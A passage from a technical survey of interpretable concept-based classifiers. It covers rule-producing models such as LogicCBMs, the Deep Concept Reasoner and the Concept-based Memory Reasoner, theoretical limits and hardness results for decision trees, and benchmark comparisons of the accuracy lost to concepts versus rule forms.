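A program can read rules more directly from a network whose units perform logical operations. *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) describes a model that recognizes human actions with layers of soft "and" and "or" units. Each connection between a concept and an "and" unit has an adjustable strength. The unit multiplies the concept's value into its result when the strength is 1, and multiplies by 1 when the strength is 0, so that the concept has no effect. After training, a program follows the nonzero connections back to the concepts and writes out the rule. The rule is exact only if training has driven every strength to 0 or 1, because the rule includes a weakly connected concept as if its strength were 1.

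*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) fixes the concepts for each unit and lets training choose the operation. Each unit takes two concepts and computes fuzzy versions of all 16 logical operations possible on two inputs. Training learns 16 weights that add up to 1, and the unit outputs the largest weighted result. A linear layer then combines the units' outputs for each label, so the prediction is a weighted sum of small formulas rather than one long rule.

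This allows relations that a linear layer over single concepts can't express. For example, arctic foxes have either white or brown fur, depending on the season. An "exclusive or" unit computes this as a + b − 2ab, where a and b are the values for white and brown fur. If both values are 0.5, the result is 0.5. Writing the same relation as "(a and not b) or (not a and b)" and using the product operators gives 0.44, so this is another case where equivalent formulas give different values.

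A printed formula can mislead readers if it names a unit after its largest weight. A unit with a weight of 0.5 on "and" and 0.4 on "or" behaves like "and" when both concepts are present (0.5 against 0.4) but like "or" when only one is (0 against 0.4). Implications can also mislead. Vemuri and colleagues found that their model represents the Ringed Kingfisher partly by the formula "if the wing is spotted, the upperparts are black". This formula is logically true of every bird without a spotted wing, so those birds also get points toward Ringed Kingfisher.

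Vemuri and colleagues tried learning which concepts to pair, but random pairs worked equally well, so they use those. They suspect that there are enough units for useful relations to turn up anyway. This is efficient, but the formulas a person reads are the best available among arbitrary pairs of concepts, and a different random draw would give different formulas.

### Generating a rule for each input

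The Deep Concept Reasoner, the model in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, produces a new conjunctive rule for every input. It makes its prediction by evaluating this rule on the concepts' truth values, so the rule it prints is the one it used, unless the implementation has a bug.

Two small neural networks generate the rule for each label. Both read the concept embeddings, one concept at a time. The role network outputs a number near 1 if the concept should appear as it is, and near 0 if it should appear negated. The relevance network outputs a number near 1 if the concept should be in the rule at all. With the Gödel operators, the model computes the prediction in three steps, where c is the concept's truth value:

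literal = min( max(1 − role, c), max(1 − c, role) )

filtered literal = max(1 − relevance, literal)

prediction = the smallest filtered literal

The first formula returns c when the role is 1 and 1 − c when the role is 0. The second replaces an irrelevant literal with 1, which can't affect the minimum.

Take a fruit that is 0.9 soft, 0.2 round and 0.8 yellow, and suppose that the networks generate the rule "yellow and not round" for bananas:

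| Concept | Truth value | Role | Relevance | Literal | Filtered literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| round | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| yellow | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The smallest value is 0.8, so the model predicts "banana" with a truth value of 0.8. The product version of "and" would give 0.64.

In this example, the role and relevance scores are exactly 0 or 1, but real networks don't guarantee this. If the relevance of "soft" were 0.4, its filtered literal would be 0.6, and the prediction would drop from 0.8 to 0.6. A program that prints only concepts with a relevance above 0.5 would still print "yellow and not round", so a person would see a rounded version of the rule the model evaluated.

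To keep rules short, the model determines each concept's relevance by comparing its score with the average over all concepts. If the scores are all equal, every concept gets a relevance of 0.5. Developers can adjust this comparison with a single setting to get longer or shorter rules. Because the same two networks process every concept, the model can also accept a different list of concepts later without retraining.

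A rule of this form makes it easy to find what would change a prediction. A program inverts the truth value of the most relevant concept, then the next, until the label changes. In the example, inverting "yellow" from 0.8 to 0.2 would lower the minimum to 0.2, and the fruit would no longer count as a banana.

The model's general behavior is much harder to describe. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* proposes collecting the rules generated for all the training examples, converting them to plain logic and joining them with "or". But each rule was meant for one input. Suppose that, to recognize bananas, the model generates the rule "yellow" for a banana and "yellow and not round" for a lemon. The lemon is round, so its own rule correctly rejects it, but the joined formula accepts it because being yellow is enough. A new input may also get a rule that never came up in training.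 Debot and colleagues conclude that nobody can inspect the global behavior of the Deep Concept Reasoner.

The two networks produce the rule from the embeddings, which contain more information about the input than the concepts' truth values do. Two fruits with identical truth values can therefore get different rules and different labels. A reader can easily follow how a rule is evaluated, but can't see why the networks produced that rule.

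Yang adapts the role and relevance networks to restaurant reviews but gives up the design's main advantage. A neural layer predicts the final label from the text features and the concept embeddings. The model learns the rule alongside the label as a separate output, because Yang expected a classifier that relied on the rule alone to perform badly. Yang's formula for evaluating the rule also leaves out the concepts' truth values and contains only the role and relevance scores. A reader who sees such a rule next to a prediction therefore learns little about how the model made that prediction.

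### Selecting from a learned rulebook

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner of Debot and colleagues also evaluates a rule to get its prediction, but it can use only rules from a fixed list. Each label has its own rulebook, whose size the developers set in advance. A neural network called the selector reads the input and distributes a total weight of 1 among the rules. The model then computes

probability of the label = sum over all rules of (selector weight × truth of the rule)

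A rule's truth value is the product of one factor per concept. If the encoder gives a concept probability p, its factor is p when the concept has a positive role in the rule, 1 − p when it has a negative role, and 1 when it is irrelevant. This is the product version of "and". If the encoder's errors on different concepts are independent, it equals the probability that all the rule's conditions hold.

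Suppose the rulebook for "apple" has one rule for red apples, "red and round", and one for green apples, "not red and round". For a certain fruit, the encoder gives 0.9 for red and 0.9 for round. The first rule has a truth of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second a truth of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the selector weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the model predicts "apple" with a probability of

0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.648 + 0.018 = 0.666

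With hard concepts, both "red" and "round" would count as present. The first rule would be true and the second false, so the result would be 0.8, the weight of the true rule.

The selector can change the prediction. If it gave the weights 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the probability would be 0.234, and the model would reject the fruit even though the concepts and rules were the same. But the probability is always a weighted average of the rules' truth values, so in this example it must stay between 0.09 and 0.81. If all the rules are false, the prediction is negative whatever weights the selector gives.

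Each rule in the rulebook starts as a vector of numbers. A neural network decodes the vector into the probabilities that each concept plays a positive, negative or irrelevant role in the rule. The decoding is smooth, so training can gradually turn one rule into another. After training, the program keeps only the most likely role for each concept, which leaves a list of ordinary conjunctive rules. During training, the model evaluates the rules on the true concept values, not on the encoder's estimates, so the rules cannot adapt to hidden information in those estimates.

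Rules can produce accurate predictions without being meaningful. If a rulebook contained one rule that is always true and others that are almost never true, the selector could produce any label by choosing between them. Debot and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that favors rules resembling the cases they apply to. For every example that has the label, they compare the rule with the example's true concepts. A literal counts as 1 if it matches the example and 0 if it contradicts it, and a concept irrelevant to the rule counts as 0.5. The rule's score is the product of these values.

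Suppose one rule has to cover two red, round apples, one firm and one soft. The rule "red and round and not soft" scores 1 on the firm apple and 0 on the soft one, while "red and round" scores 0.5 on both. Training in effect multiplies the scores of different examples, so it favors the shorter rule, which gets 0.25 against 0. If all apples were firm, it would favor the longer rule.

So the term pulls each rule toward a description of a typical case. Because each concept left out of a rule halves the score, the rule includes every property the cases share, even those that don't help distinguish them from other fruits. This can make rules long, and long conjunctions are fragile. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, point out that a single wrong concept can make such a rule false. If the encoder gets each concept right 95% of the time, with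 independent errors, all the literals in a ten-literal rule are right in 60% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a rule with 100 literals.

The term applies only to examples that have the label. When the model decides that a fruit is not an apple, the selected rule is one that failed, and it may have little to do with the fruit. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that their model explains only positive predictions.

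A later version, described in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), also uses the rulebook to predict concepts. The encoder predicts only some concepts directly, and rules derive the rest from those. A driving model might detect a pedestrian, derive "danger in front" from that, and derive "press the brakes" from the danger. Correcting "pedestrian" then updates everything that depends on it, whereas in most concept models a correction leaves the other concepts unchanged.

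Rules that refer to each other could become circular, with A depending on B and B on A. The model prevents this by learning a priority for each concept and allowing a rule to use only concepts with a higher priority than the one it defines. It evaluates each rule on yes-or-no values rather than using fuzzy operators. The concepts' roles are also definite during training, because the program samples them from the learned probabilities. It then computes the gradients as if it had used the probabilities themselves. This technique, called straight-through estimation, lets the model train with real logic, although the gradients are only approximate. The selector is still a neural network, and it reads an embedding of the input as well as the concepts.

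### Choosing which expressions to allow

Conjunctive rules are not the easiest form for everyone or for every task. De Santis and colleagues keep the selector but replace the rules with "experts", which are short mathematical expressions over the concepts. The user supplies a list of permitted operators, such as plus and times, and training may use only those. They write every expression as a tree, with operators at the branching points and concepts or numbers at the ends. (It has nothing to do with a decision tree, apart from the shape.)

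Many earlier models are special cases. A concept bottleneck model with a linear predictor has one expert, a weighted sum. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner has several experts, all conjunctions. De Santis and colleagues add two combinations, one of which uses several weighted sums, so that the same concept can count for a label in some inputs and against it in others. A sum is also less fragile than a conjunction, because a wrong concept changes only one of its terms.

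The other combination looks for the form of the expressions as well as the numbers in them. It trains in three stages:

1. Train the encoder and the selector with small neural networks in place of the expressions. The selector learns to divide the inputs among these networks.
2. For each group of inputs, search for a short expression that fits the data. The search program keeps a population of candidate formulas, alters and combines them, and favors those that are both accurate and simple.
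3. Replace the neural networks with the expressions, and adjust the numbers in them together with the encoder and the selector.

Developers can repeat the search with different operators for another user without retraining the encoder and the selector from scratch. De Santis and colleagues tested this on images of a pendulum, where the task is to compute its horizontal position from its angle. With the full list of operators, the search found the correct six-part formula, 8 × sin(angle) + 10, whose average error of 0.46 matched a neural predictor's. Without sine, but with plus, minus and times, the expressions grew to about 19 parts and the error rose to 2.12. Restricting a model to familiar operators can therefore make it less accurate and harder to read if the true relation needs a missing operator.

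The search takes a lot of computing time when there are many operators or concepts. Developers must also set the number of experts beforehand. More experts can make up for missing concepts, but they give readers more expressions to check and make predictions depend more on the selector.

### What people can read, and when

The designs differ in what a person can inspect before anyone uses the model. All rely on a neural encoder, which the table leaves out.

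| Design | Readable before use | Readable only for a given input | Stays neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Explained Networks, including the entropy-based layer | An approximate formula for each label | The row of the truth table that the input matches | The network that computes the label |
| LogicCBM | All formulas and their weights, if each unit has settled on one operation | Which formulas contributed most | Nothing else |
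| Deep Concept Reasoner | A summary of rules from the training examples | The rule that produces the label | The networks that generate the rule |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | Every rule that the model can use | The weight of each rule | The selector |
| Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts | Every expression that the model can use | The weight of each expression | The selector |

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical test for comparing such models. By this test, a system is interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. Trying every case is impractical, since 20 yes-or-no concepts already have about a million combinations, but a readable rule lets a person forecast many cases at once.

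An extracted formula makes it easy to forecast the model's output, but the forecasts may be wrong. As Barbiero and colleagues note, a formula that stands in for the original model must be understandable to the person using it and must behave like the model. The Deep Concept Reasoner meets the second requirement for any single input. But its user can forecast only what would happen if that input's concepts changed and the rule stayed the same. They can't forecast the output for a new input until the model produces a rule for it.

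A fixed list of rules or expressions improves on this because it is finite. De Santis and colleagues compared two models' weights for the concept "brown underparts" in one bird species, the Crested Auklet. The first model generates new linear weights for each photograph, and its weights for the concept covered a continuous range. Their own model has two linear experts, so it has exactly two weights for the concept, and a person can look up both.

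Even with the complete rulebook, a reader can predict only some of the model's outputs. Barbiero and colleagues compare models of this kind to a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that makes it easy to use by showing which one. In the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, the selector plays the role of the light, and the rulebook doesn't show when it will choose each rule. If every rule for "apple" includes "not blue", a reader knows that the model will never label a fruit an apple when "blue" is certain. But if a fruit satisfies one rule and fails another, as the red apple did above, the label depends on which rule the selector chooses, so the reader can't predict it from the rules alone.

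## What theory says about the accuracy cost of readable rules

The loss from the concepts and the loss from the rule form add up to the whole accuracy gap between a black box and a tree. If A stands for accuracy,

A(black box) − A(tree) = [A(black box) − A(neural predictor)] + [A(neural predictor) − A(tree)]

The first bracket is the loss from the concepts and the second is the loss from the rule form. If the black box gets 90% of fruits right, the neural predictor 84% and the tree 81%, the loss is 6 points from the concepts and 3 points from the rule form.

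A better tree can reduce only the loss from the rule form. With yes-or-no concepts, the most accurate predictor gives each combination of concept values its most common label. If 70% of red, round fruits are apples and 30% are tomatoes, any predictor that uses only "red" and "round" will misclassify at least 30% of them. Debot and Marra consider some loss of this kind inevitable in practice, because people can rarely list concepts that capture everything relevant to the label.

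The split only works if both predictors receive the same values. If the neural predictor receives probabilities and the tree receives yes-or-no values, the second bracket also includes any accuracy lost by rounding the probabilities.

### How size limits cost accuracy

In principle, using a decision tree or logic rules need not reduce accuracy. There are 2^k combinations of k yes-or-no concepts, and a tree that tests every concept on every path has one leaf for each combination. Since each leaf can hold any label, such a tree can express any function of the concepts, including the one a neural predictor has learned. Conjunctive rules can do the same, with one rule for each combination that should get the label, joined by "or".

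But nobody could read the full tree, which has about 5 × 10^33 leaves for the 112 concepts of CUB. The rule form loses accuracy because the tree or rule list is kept small, and how much it loses depends on the function.

The worst case is parity, where the label is "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present. Changing any one concept changes the label, so a leaf whose path skips a concept contains both "yes" and "no" cases. With ten concepts, every path must therefore test all ten, and the tree needs 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. For the same reason, every conjunctive rule must mention all ten concepts, so it covers only one combination. Half of the combinations are labeled "yes", so covering them takes 512 rules.

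A smaller tree is also useless as an approximation. If all combinations of concept values are equally common, a tree that tests at most nine concepts per path is right exactly half the time.

Majority votes also need many rules. Suppose the label is "yes" when at least six of eleven concepts are present. A rule that requires only five concepts would wrongly accept a case with just those five, so every rule must require at least six. Each case with exactly six concepts present therefore needs its own rule requiring those six. There are 462 ways to choose six concepts from eleven, so 462 rules are needed. A tree also needs 462 leaves for "no", making 924 leaves in total. A linear predictor needs only eleven equal weights, and predicts "yes" when the number of concepts present is above 5.5.

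Unlike parity, a majority vote is easy to approximate. If all combinations of concept values are equally common, a six-leaf tree that takes the majority of three of the concepts agrees with the full vote in 69% of cases.

Linear predictors also fail on some simple functions, such as XOR, where the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor computes the score w₀ + w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are 1 if their concept is present and 0 if not, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. To be right when only one concept is present, it needs w₀ + w₁ > 0 and w₀ + w₂ > 0, which add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0. To be right when neither or both are present, it needs w₀ ≤ 0 and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, which add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. The two sums contradict each other, so no choice of weights is right in all four cases.

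Trees and rule lists that express the same function can also differ greatly in size. If ten concepts form five pairs, and the label is "yes" when both concepts in at least one pair are present, five rules of two literals each express this. A tree that checks the pairs one after another has to repeat the remaining checks under several branches, so it has 63 leaves.

| The label is "yes" when | Leaves in a tree | Conjunctive rules | Linear predictor |
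|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one of two concepts is present | 4 | 2 | impossible |
| an odd number of ten concepts are present | 1,024 | 512 | impossible |
| at least six of eleven concepts are present | 924 | 462 | 11 equal weights |
| both members of any of five pairs are present | 63, checking pairs in turn | 5 | impossible |

So none of these forms is the most readable for every task. A tree will be larger or less accurate than necessary when the concepts add up like votes, and so will a weighted sum when the concepts matter only in combination.

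### When a shallow tree is close enough

Since exact trees can be huge, it matters how well a shallow one can approximate a given function. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study this for any function with two outputs, such as a neural network's yes-or-no answers, and any set of tests that a tree may use. They measure a tree's error as the share of inputs on which it differs from the function, and ask how deep the tree must be. They prove that, if the set of tests is simple enough, there are only three possibilities:

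1. For some distributions of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the function.
2. Trees can always get arbitrarily close, but no formula that depends only on the desired accuracy limits how deep they must be.
3. There is a fixed depth that suffices for every distribution of inputs and every desired accuracy.

"Simple enough" means that the tests have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a set of tests can divide data.

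Their example is a disk drawn on a plane, where the function is whether a point lies inside the disk. If the tree can test only a point's horizontal position, it can't separate points directly above one another, so it can't reproduce the disk. If it can test which side of any straight line a point lies on, it can get as close as desired but needs more and more lines as more of the data lie close to the edge. If no points fall in a thin ring around the disk, a polygon whose sides lie within the ring separates the points perfectly. The number of sides it needs depends on the width of the ring and not on the data.

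Surprisingly, there are no functions between the second and third possibilities, for which the depth would grow slowly as the required accuracy rises. Bressan and colleagues show that even a weak guarantee is enough for a fixed depth. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth d does slightly better than guessing, with an error of at most 1/2 − γ. Then on any finite set of inputs, there is a weighted mixture of such trees in which the correct trees outweigh the others on every input. A limited number r of trees drawn from this mixture will still have a correct majority on every input. Their vote can be turned into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on. The final tree has a depth of at most r × d, and r doesn't depend on the data or the desired accuracy.

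The fixed depth can be far beyond what anyone could read. For sets of tests that are not simple enough, Bressan and colleagues prove a limit of

depth ≤ d/(2γ²) × log(1/(2 × error))

With d = 3 and γ = 0.1, the factor in front of the logarithm is already 150.

For a finite list of yes-or-no concepts, the theorem reduces to the two-part split of the accuracy gap. If a black box gives different answers to two inputs with the same concept values, no tree over those concepts can match it on both. This is the first possibility, and the loss comes from the concepts. Otherwise, the black box's answers are a function of the k concepts, and a tree of depth k can always reproduce them, though some functions, such as parity, need that full depth.

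The second possibility arises when a tree tests thresholds on the encoder's probabilities. Suppose the label depends on whether "red" is more probable than "yellow". A tree that compares each probability with fixed thresholds can only approximate this comparison in steps, and it needs more steps when more fruits have nearly equal probabilities for the two colors. A linear predictor can make the same comparison with one positive and one negative weight.

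### Why good small trees are hard to find

Bressan and colleagues study whether a suitable tree exists, but not how to find it. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) proved that finding the best tree is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for finding it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

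A developer who wants to convert a trained neural predictor into a tree can query it on any combination of concepts, which provides much more information than a fixed dataset. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves that finding the smallest accurate tree remains hard even with these queries. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that it is also NP-hard to find a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size, such as two or ten times as large.

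Their proof starts with functions for which it is hard to tell whether the smallest tree has a certain size or is slightly larger. It then takes the parity of several independent copies of such a function, which multiplies together the copies' ratios between the two sizes. If one copy gives a ratio of 1.01, seventy copies give 1.01^70, or about 2.

Readers only want small trees, but *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) shows that a strict limit on size or depth doesn't make the search easy if the tree may misclassify some cases. The search stays hard even when cases with different labels never differ in more than a few features. It becomes manageable if the number of permitted errors is also small. That condition rarely holds for concept models, where incomplete concepts make many errors unavoidable.

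These are all worst-case results, and exact search does finish on many real datasets. Greedy growing is always fast, but it can miss small, perfectly accurate trees. When the label is the XOR of two concepts, for example, testing either concept gains nothing until the tree has tested the other. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, call this a "chicken and egg problem" and prove how much worse it makes greedy growing.

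Suppose two of 112 concepts determine the label by XOR, and all concepts are independent and equally often present and absent. CART can't distinguish the two relevant concepts from the rest, so it picks tests more or less at random. Each test halves the remaining cases, so 1,000 training cases run out after about ten tests. A path of ten random tests includes at least one of the relevant concepts only 17% of the time. More data barely helps, since doubling it adds only one test to each path.

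Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian describe which functions cause this trouble. If we code a present concept as 1 and an absent one as −1, any function of the concepts is a weighted sum of products such as x₁ or x₁x₂x₃. Greedy growing can succeed if these terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new concept. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition because its terms introduce the concepts one at a time. XOR does not meet it because its only term, x₁x₂, introduces two concepts at once.

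The number of training cases that greedy growing needs rises exponentially with the number of concepts if a function fails this condition, but only logarithmically if the function meets it and its weights don't happen to cancel out. Choosing the tree that fits the data best requires only logarithmically many training cases either way.

A function that only narrowly meets the condition can still take many cases to learn. The function αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets it for any nonzero α, but greedy tree growing needs on the order of 1/α² cases to learn it, or roughly 10,000 when α is 0.01.

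Neural networks don't necessarily share this weakness. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian cite a 2024 proof that a small network can learn XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of concepts. On XOR, an experimenter would find such a network much more accurate than a CART tree, although a tree with four leaves can represent XOR exactly. The measured gap may therefore reflect how the developers grew the tree, not what trees can express.

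Real concepts are rarely perfectly balanced, as Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian acknowledge. If each concept in the XOR example were present in 60% of cases, the label would be "yes" in 40% of cases with the first concept and 60% of cases without it. CART could detect that difference with enough data.

Schwartz and colleagues' results on the MONK problems show the effect in practice. Averaged across different levels of deferring, exact search scored 100.0 on MONK-1 and ordinary CART scored 94.1. On MONK-2, where the label depends on a count of features, exact search scored 72.5, while CART scored 51.6 or 54.3, depending on its splitting measure. On MONK-3, which has a simpler rule, CART was slightly ahead, 99.8 to 99.4. Each test set has only about 40 to 50 cases, so only the MONK-2 difference is large enough to be convincing by itself.

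### A selector that decides everything

A better tree can't reduce the loss from the concepts, but a side channel can. Debot and colleagues prove that their Concept-based Memory Reasoner, in which a neural selector picks a rule from a fixed rulebook, can match any neural yes-or-no classifier, whatever the concepts are. Their proof uses a rulebook with three rules for the label:

- a rule that is always true, because every concept is irrelevant to it
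- a rule that requires every concept to be present
- a rule that requires every concept to be absent

Because the selector reads the whole input, it can produce whatever answers a black box would. To answer "yes", it picks the rule that is always true. To answer "no", it picks a rule that is false for that input. If any concept is absent, this is the rule that requires all concepts to be present. Otherwise, it is the rule that requires all of them to be absent.

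The theorem is stated for more than three rules, but three are enough for the proof, and even two would be. With the rules "red" and "not red", exactly one is true of any fruit, so the selector can always get the required answer by picking either the true rule or the false one.

Even an ordinary-looking rulebook can give the selector this power. With the earlier rules for red and green apples, "red and round" and "not red and round", the selector can give any round fruit either label. The concepts determine the label only for fruits that aren't round, because neither rule holds for them.

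The theorem therefore doesn't show that rules can be readable without losing accuracy. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that with their three rules the selector stands in for the label, and the proof leaves out the training term that discourages such rulebooks.

Debot and Marra point out that this kind of universality generally comes from the side channel. Without a side channel, the number of rules limits which functions of the concepts the rulebook can express. They also show that a side channel can make up for a weak rule form, even when the concepts are complete. A linear layer can't compute the XOR of two concepts a and b, but it can if two extra neurons carry "a and not b" and "b and not a", because it then only has to add them. High accuracy in a model with a side channel may therefore hide a loss caused by the concepts, the rule form, or both.

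### What smarter deferring can gain

For trees with deferring leaves, Schwartz and colleagues explain the good results of their simplest method, CART-and-convert, with a bound on how far a converted tree can fall behind the best possible deferring tree when both may defer the same share of cases:

difference in error ≤ R(1 − 2R*) + δ + α

R is the error of the CART tree before any leaf defers, and R* is the error of the best tree that never defers. δ measures how far the choice of deferring leaves is from the best choice for that tree. α measures how unevenly the black box's errors fall across the groups of cases that a tree can separate. It is zero if the black box is equally accurate everywhere.

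The main term comes from the case where δ and α are zero. Let z be the loss from deferring a case, which is the black box's error rate plus the penalty λ for an unreadable prediction. The converted tree can defer nothing, for a loss of R, or everything, for a loss of z, so its loss is at most the smaller of the two. With two labels, the majority label in a leaf is wrong at most half the time, so when z is below one half, deferring can't reduce a leaf's loss below 2z times its original value. The best deferring tree's total loss is therefore at least 2zR*. The gap between these two bounds is widest when z equals R, where it is R − 2RR*, or R(1 − 2R*).

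If CART finds the best tree and that tree's error is 10%, the bound is 0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The worst case is an error of 25%, which gives 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, or 12.5 points. If CART falls short of the best tree by ε, the worst case rises to (1 + 2ε)²/8, which is 18 points when ε is 0.1.

These limits are loose, especially for accurate trees. A converted tree with the best choice of deferring leaves never has a higher error than the tree it came from, so at 10% error the difference can't exceed 10 points even without the theorem, which lowers that limit only to 8. If α adds 2 points or more, the bound no longer rules anything out. At 25% error, this happens once α reaches 12.5 points. α is exactly 12.5 points in Schwartz and colleagues' artificial dataset, where the black box is perfect on half of the cases and guesses on the other half. All 25 points of its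 overall error fall in the half where it guesses, while an even spread would put only 12.5 there.

The bound compares two ways of building deferring trees, so it does not show how much accuracy a readable tree loses relative to the black box. It also covers only tasks with two labels, so it does not apply to CUB, which has 200 species.

On real data, the differences were much smaller than the bound allows. Averaged over 15 datasets, the two versions of CART-and-convert scored 84.84 and 84.86, exact search scored 85.39, and PI-CART scored 85.44, a spread of 0.60 points. These averages exclude the MONK problems and two datasets on which exact search ran out of memory. On 10 of the 15 datasets, the methods were within 1.2 points of each other.

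The larger differences came from small datasets and did not consistently favor any method. On 208 sonar recordings, PI-CART beat CART-and-convert by about 11 points, but the test set had only 63 cases, so each case counts for 1.6 points. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe boards, CART-and-convert scored 95.1 and exact search 91.4, even though exact search had proved its trees optimal for the training data at every penalty. Schwartz and colleagues found the same pattern on average when they compared the methods on the objective itself, which is the error plus the penalty for deferring. Exact search did 0.46 points better than the Gini version of CART-and-convert on the training data but 0.34 points worse on the test data.

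## Accuracy comparisons on shared benchmarks

Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that a concept bottleneck model can come close to the accuracy of a black box. But their models passed soft concepts to linear or neural task predictors, so the finding doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a tree or a set of rules. Measuring this requires giving the same concepts to several task predictors and running a black box on the same inputs.

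Two papers from 2024 come close to this design. Debot and colleagues compared eight models on six tasks, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared trees with a neural predictor on three tasks. For photographs, both papers used ResNet-18, a small image network from 2016. A better encoder would detect the concepts more reliably.

### What the scores measure

Ragkousis and Parbhoo report ordinary accuracy, the share of cases that get the right label. Debot and colleagues use a stricter measure, subset accuracy, on five of their six tasks. Their models predict each label separately as true or false, and an input counts as correct only if all the predictions are right. For CelebA, a model must predict "wavy hair", "black hair" and "male" correctly for the same photograph. If it got each one right 80% of the time, independently, its subset accuracy would be 51%.

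For CUB, Debot and colleagues used 10 of the 200 species as labels, and each makes up about 0.5% of the photographs. A model that always answers "no" would be right about 99.5% of the time, so they report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that the model scores a random photograph of the species higher than a random photograph of another bird, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

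### The two losses on nine tasks

All the trees and neural predictors in the table received hard concepts. The last two columns split the gap between the black box and the tree into the loss from the black box to the neural predictor and the loss from the neural predictor to the tree. A negative loss means that the more restricted model did better. The losses are calculated from unrounded scores.

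| Task | Source | Black box | Neural predictor | Tree | Loss from the concepts | Loss from the rule form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Debot and colleagues | 65.3 | 50.3 | 49.6 | 15.0 | 0.7 |
| CUB, 10 species (AUC) | Debot and colleagues | 64.1 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| CEBaB | Debot and colleagues | 88.7 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Digit addition | Debot and colleagues | 83.3 | 97.4 | 96.7 | −14.1 | 0.7 |
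| Digit addition without the concepts 0 and 1 | Debot and colleagues | 83.3 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 10.8 | −5.1 |
| Colored digits, even or odd | Debot and colleagues | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| CUB, 200 species, 45 concepts | Ragkousis and Parbhoo | 84.4 | 56.1 | 46.5 | 28.3 | 9.6 |
| MIMIC | Ragkousis and Parbhoo | 92.7 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Morpho-MNIST | Ragkousis and Parbhoo | 100.0 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 53.7 | −0.9 |

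On seven of the nine tasks, predicting through concepts loses more accuracy than replacing the neural predictor with a tree. On the other two, the black box is no more accurate than the concept model. Outside CUB, the tree is never more than one point behind the neural predictor, and some of those small gaps may be due to chance. Debot and colleagues averaged three training runs, and their gaps on CelebA, CEBaB and full digit addition are all less than twice the standard error. Their four-point gap on CUB is about seven times its standard error. Ragkousis and Parbhoo give no margins of error.

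The loss from the concepts has different causes on different datasets. For CUB, Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of the 112 concepts to simulate an incomplete list. For MIMIC, they computed each organ-failure score from measurements such as creatinine and blood pressure, then reduced its five values to "normal", "moderate" and "severe". The encoder predicts 98.7% of these concepts correctly, so most of the ten lost points must come from information the three levels leave out. Debot and colleagues kept all 112 concepts for CUB, but their encoder predicts only about 86% of the values correctly, which is roughly 16 errors per photograph.

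The measured loss also depends on how strong the black box is. For CUB, Debot and colleagues trained a small network on fixed ResNet-18 features, and it ranks birds only moderately better than chance. A stronger black box would have made the loss from using concepts larger. On digit addition, their black box learned from the sums alone, while the concept models also learned which digit each image shows. The black box's result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 8.7 points.

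### Why trees do worst on CUB

The tree is clearly behind in both CUB experiments. Its four-point AUC gap to the neural predictor is larger than it looks, because guessing already scores 50. The black box is 14.1 points above guessing, the neural predictor 5.8 and the tree 1.8.

Encoder errors are a likely reason. In Ragkousis and Parbhoo's experiment, all birds of a species have the same true concept values, so the tree learns from at most 200 different patterns, all free of mistakes. When it classifies a photograph, it gets the encoder's estimates, which are 94.8% accurate. If a path has eight tests and the errors are independent, all eight answers are right for only 65% of birds. One wrong answer sends a bird to the wrong leaf, whereas a neural predictor can still predict the right species when most of the 45 values fit it.

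The AUC may also put a fully grown tree at a disadvantage. Most of its leaves give only a yes or no, so it can't rank one doubtful bird above another. For a model that gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the share of the species' photographs it accepts and the share of other photographs it rejects. A tree that rejects nearly all other birds and scores 51.8 would accept only about 4% of the right ones. A neural predictor can raise its AUC by ranking the right birds higher, even if it never answers "yes".

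Debot and colleagues also varied more than the predictor on CUB. The single tree and the neural predictor received concepts from different encoders, though the encoders were almost equally accurate (86.0% and 86.3%).

### Where the tree beats the neural predictor

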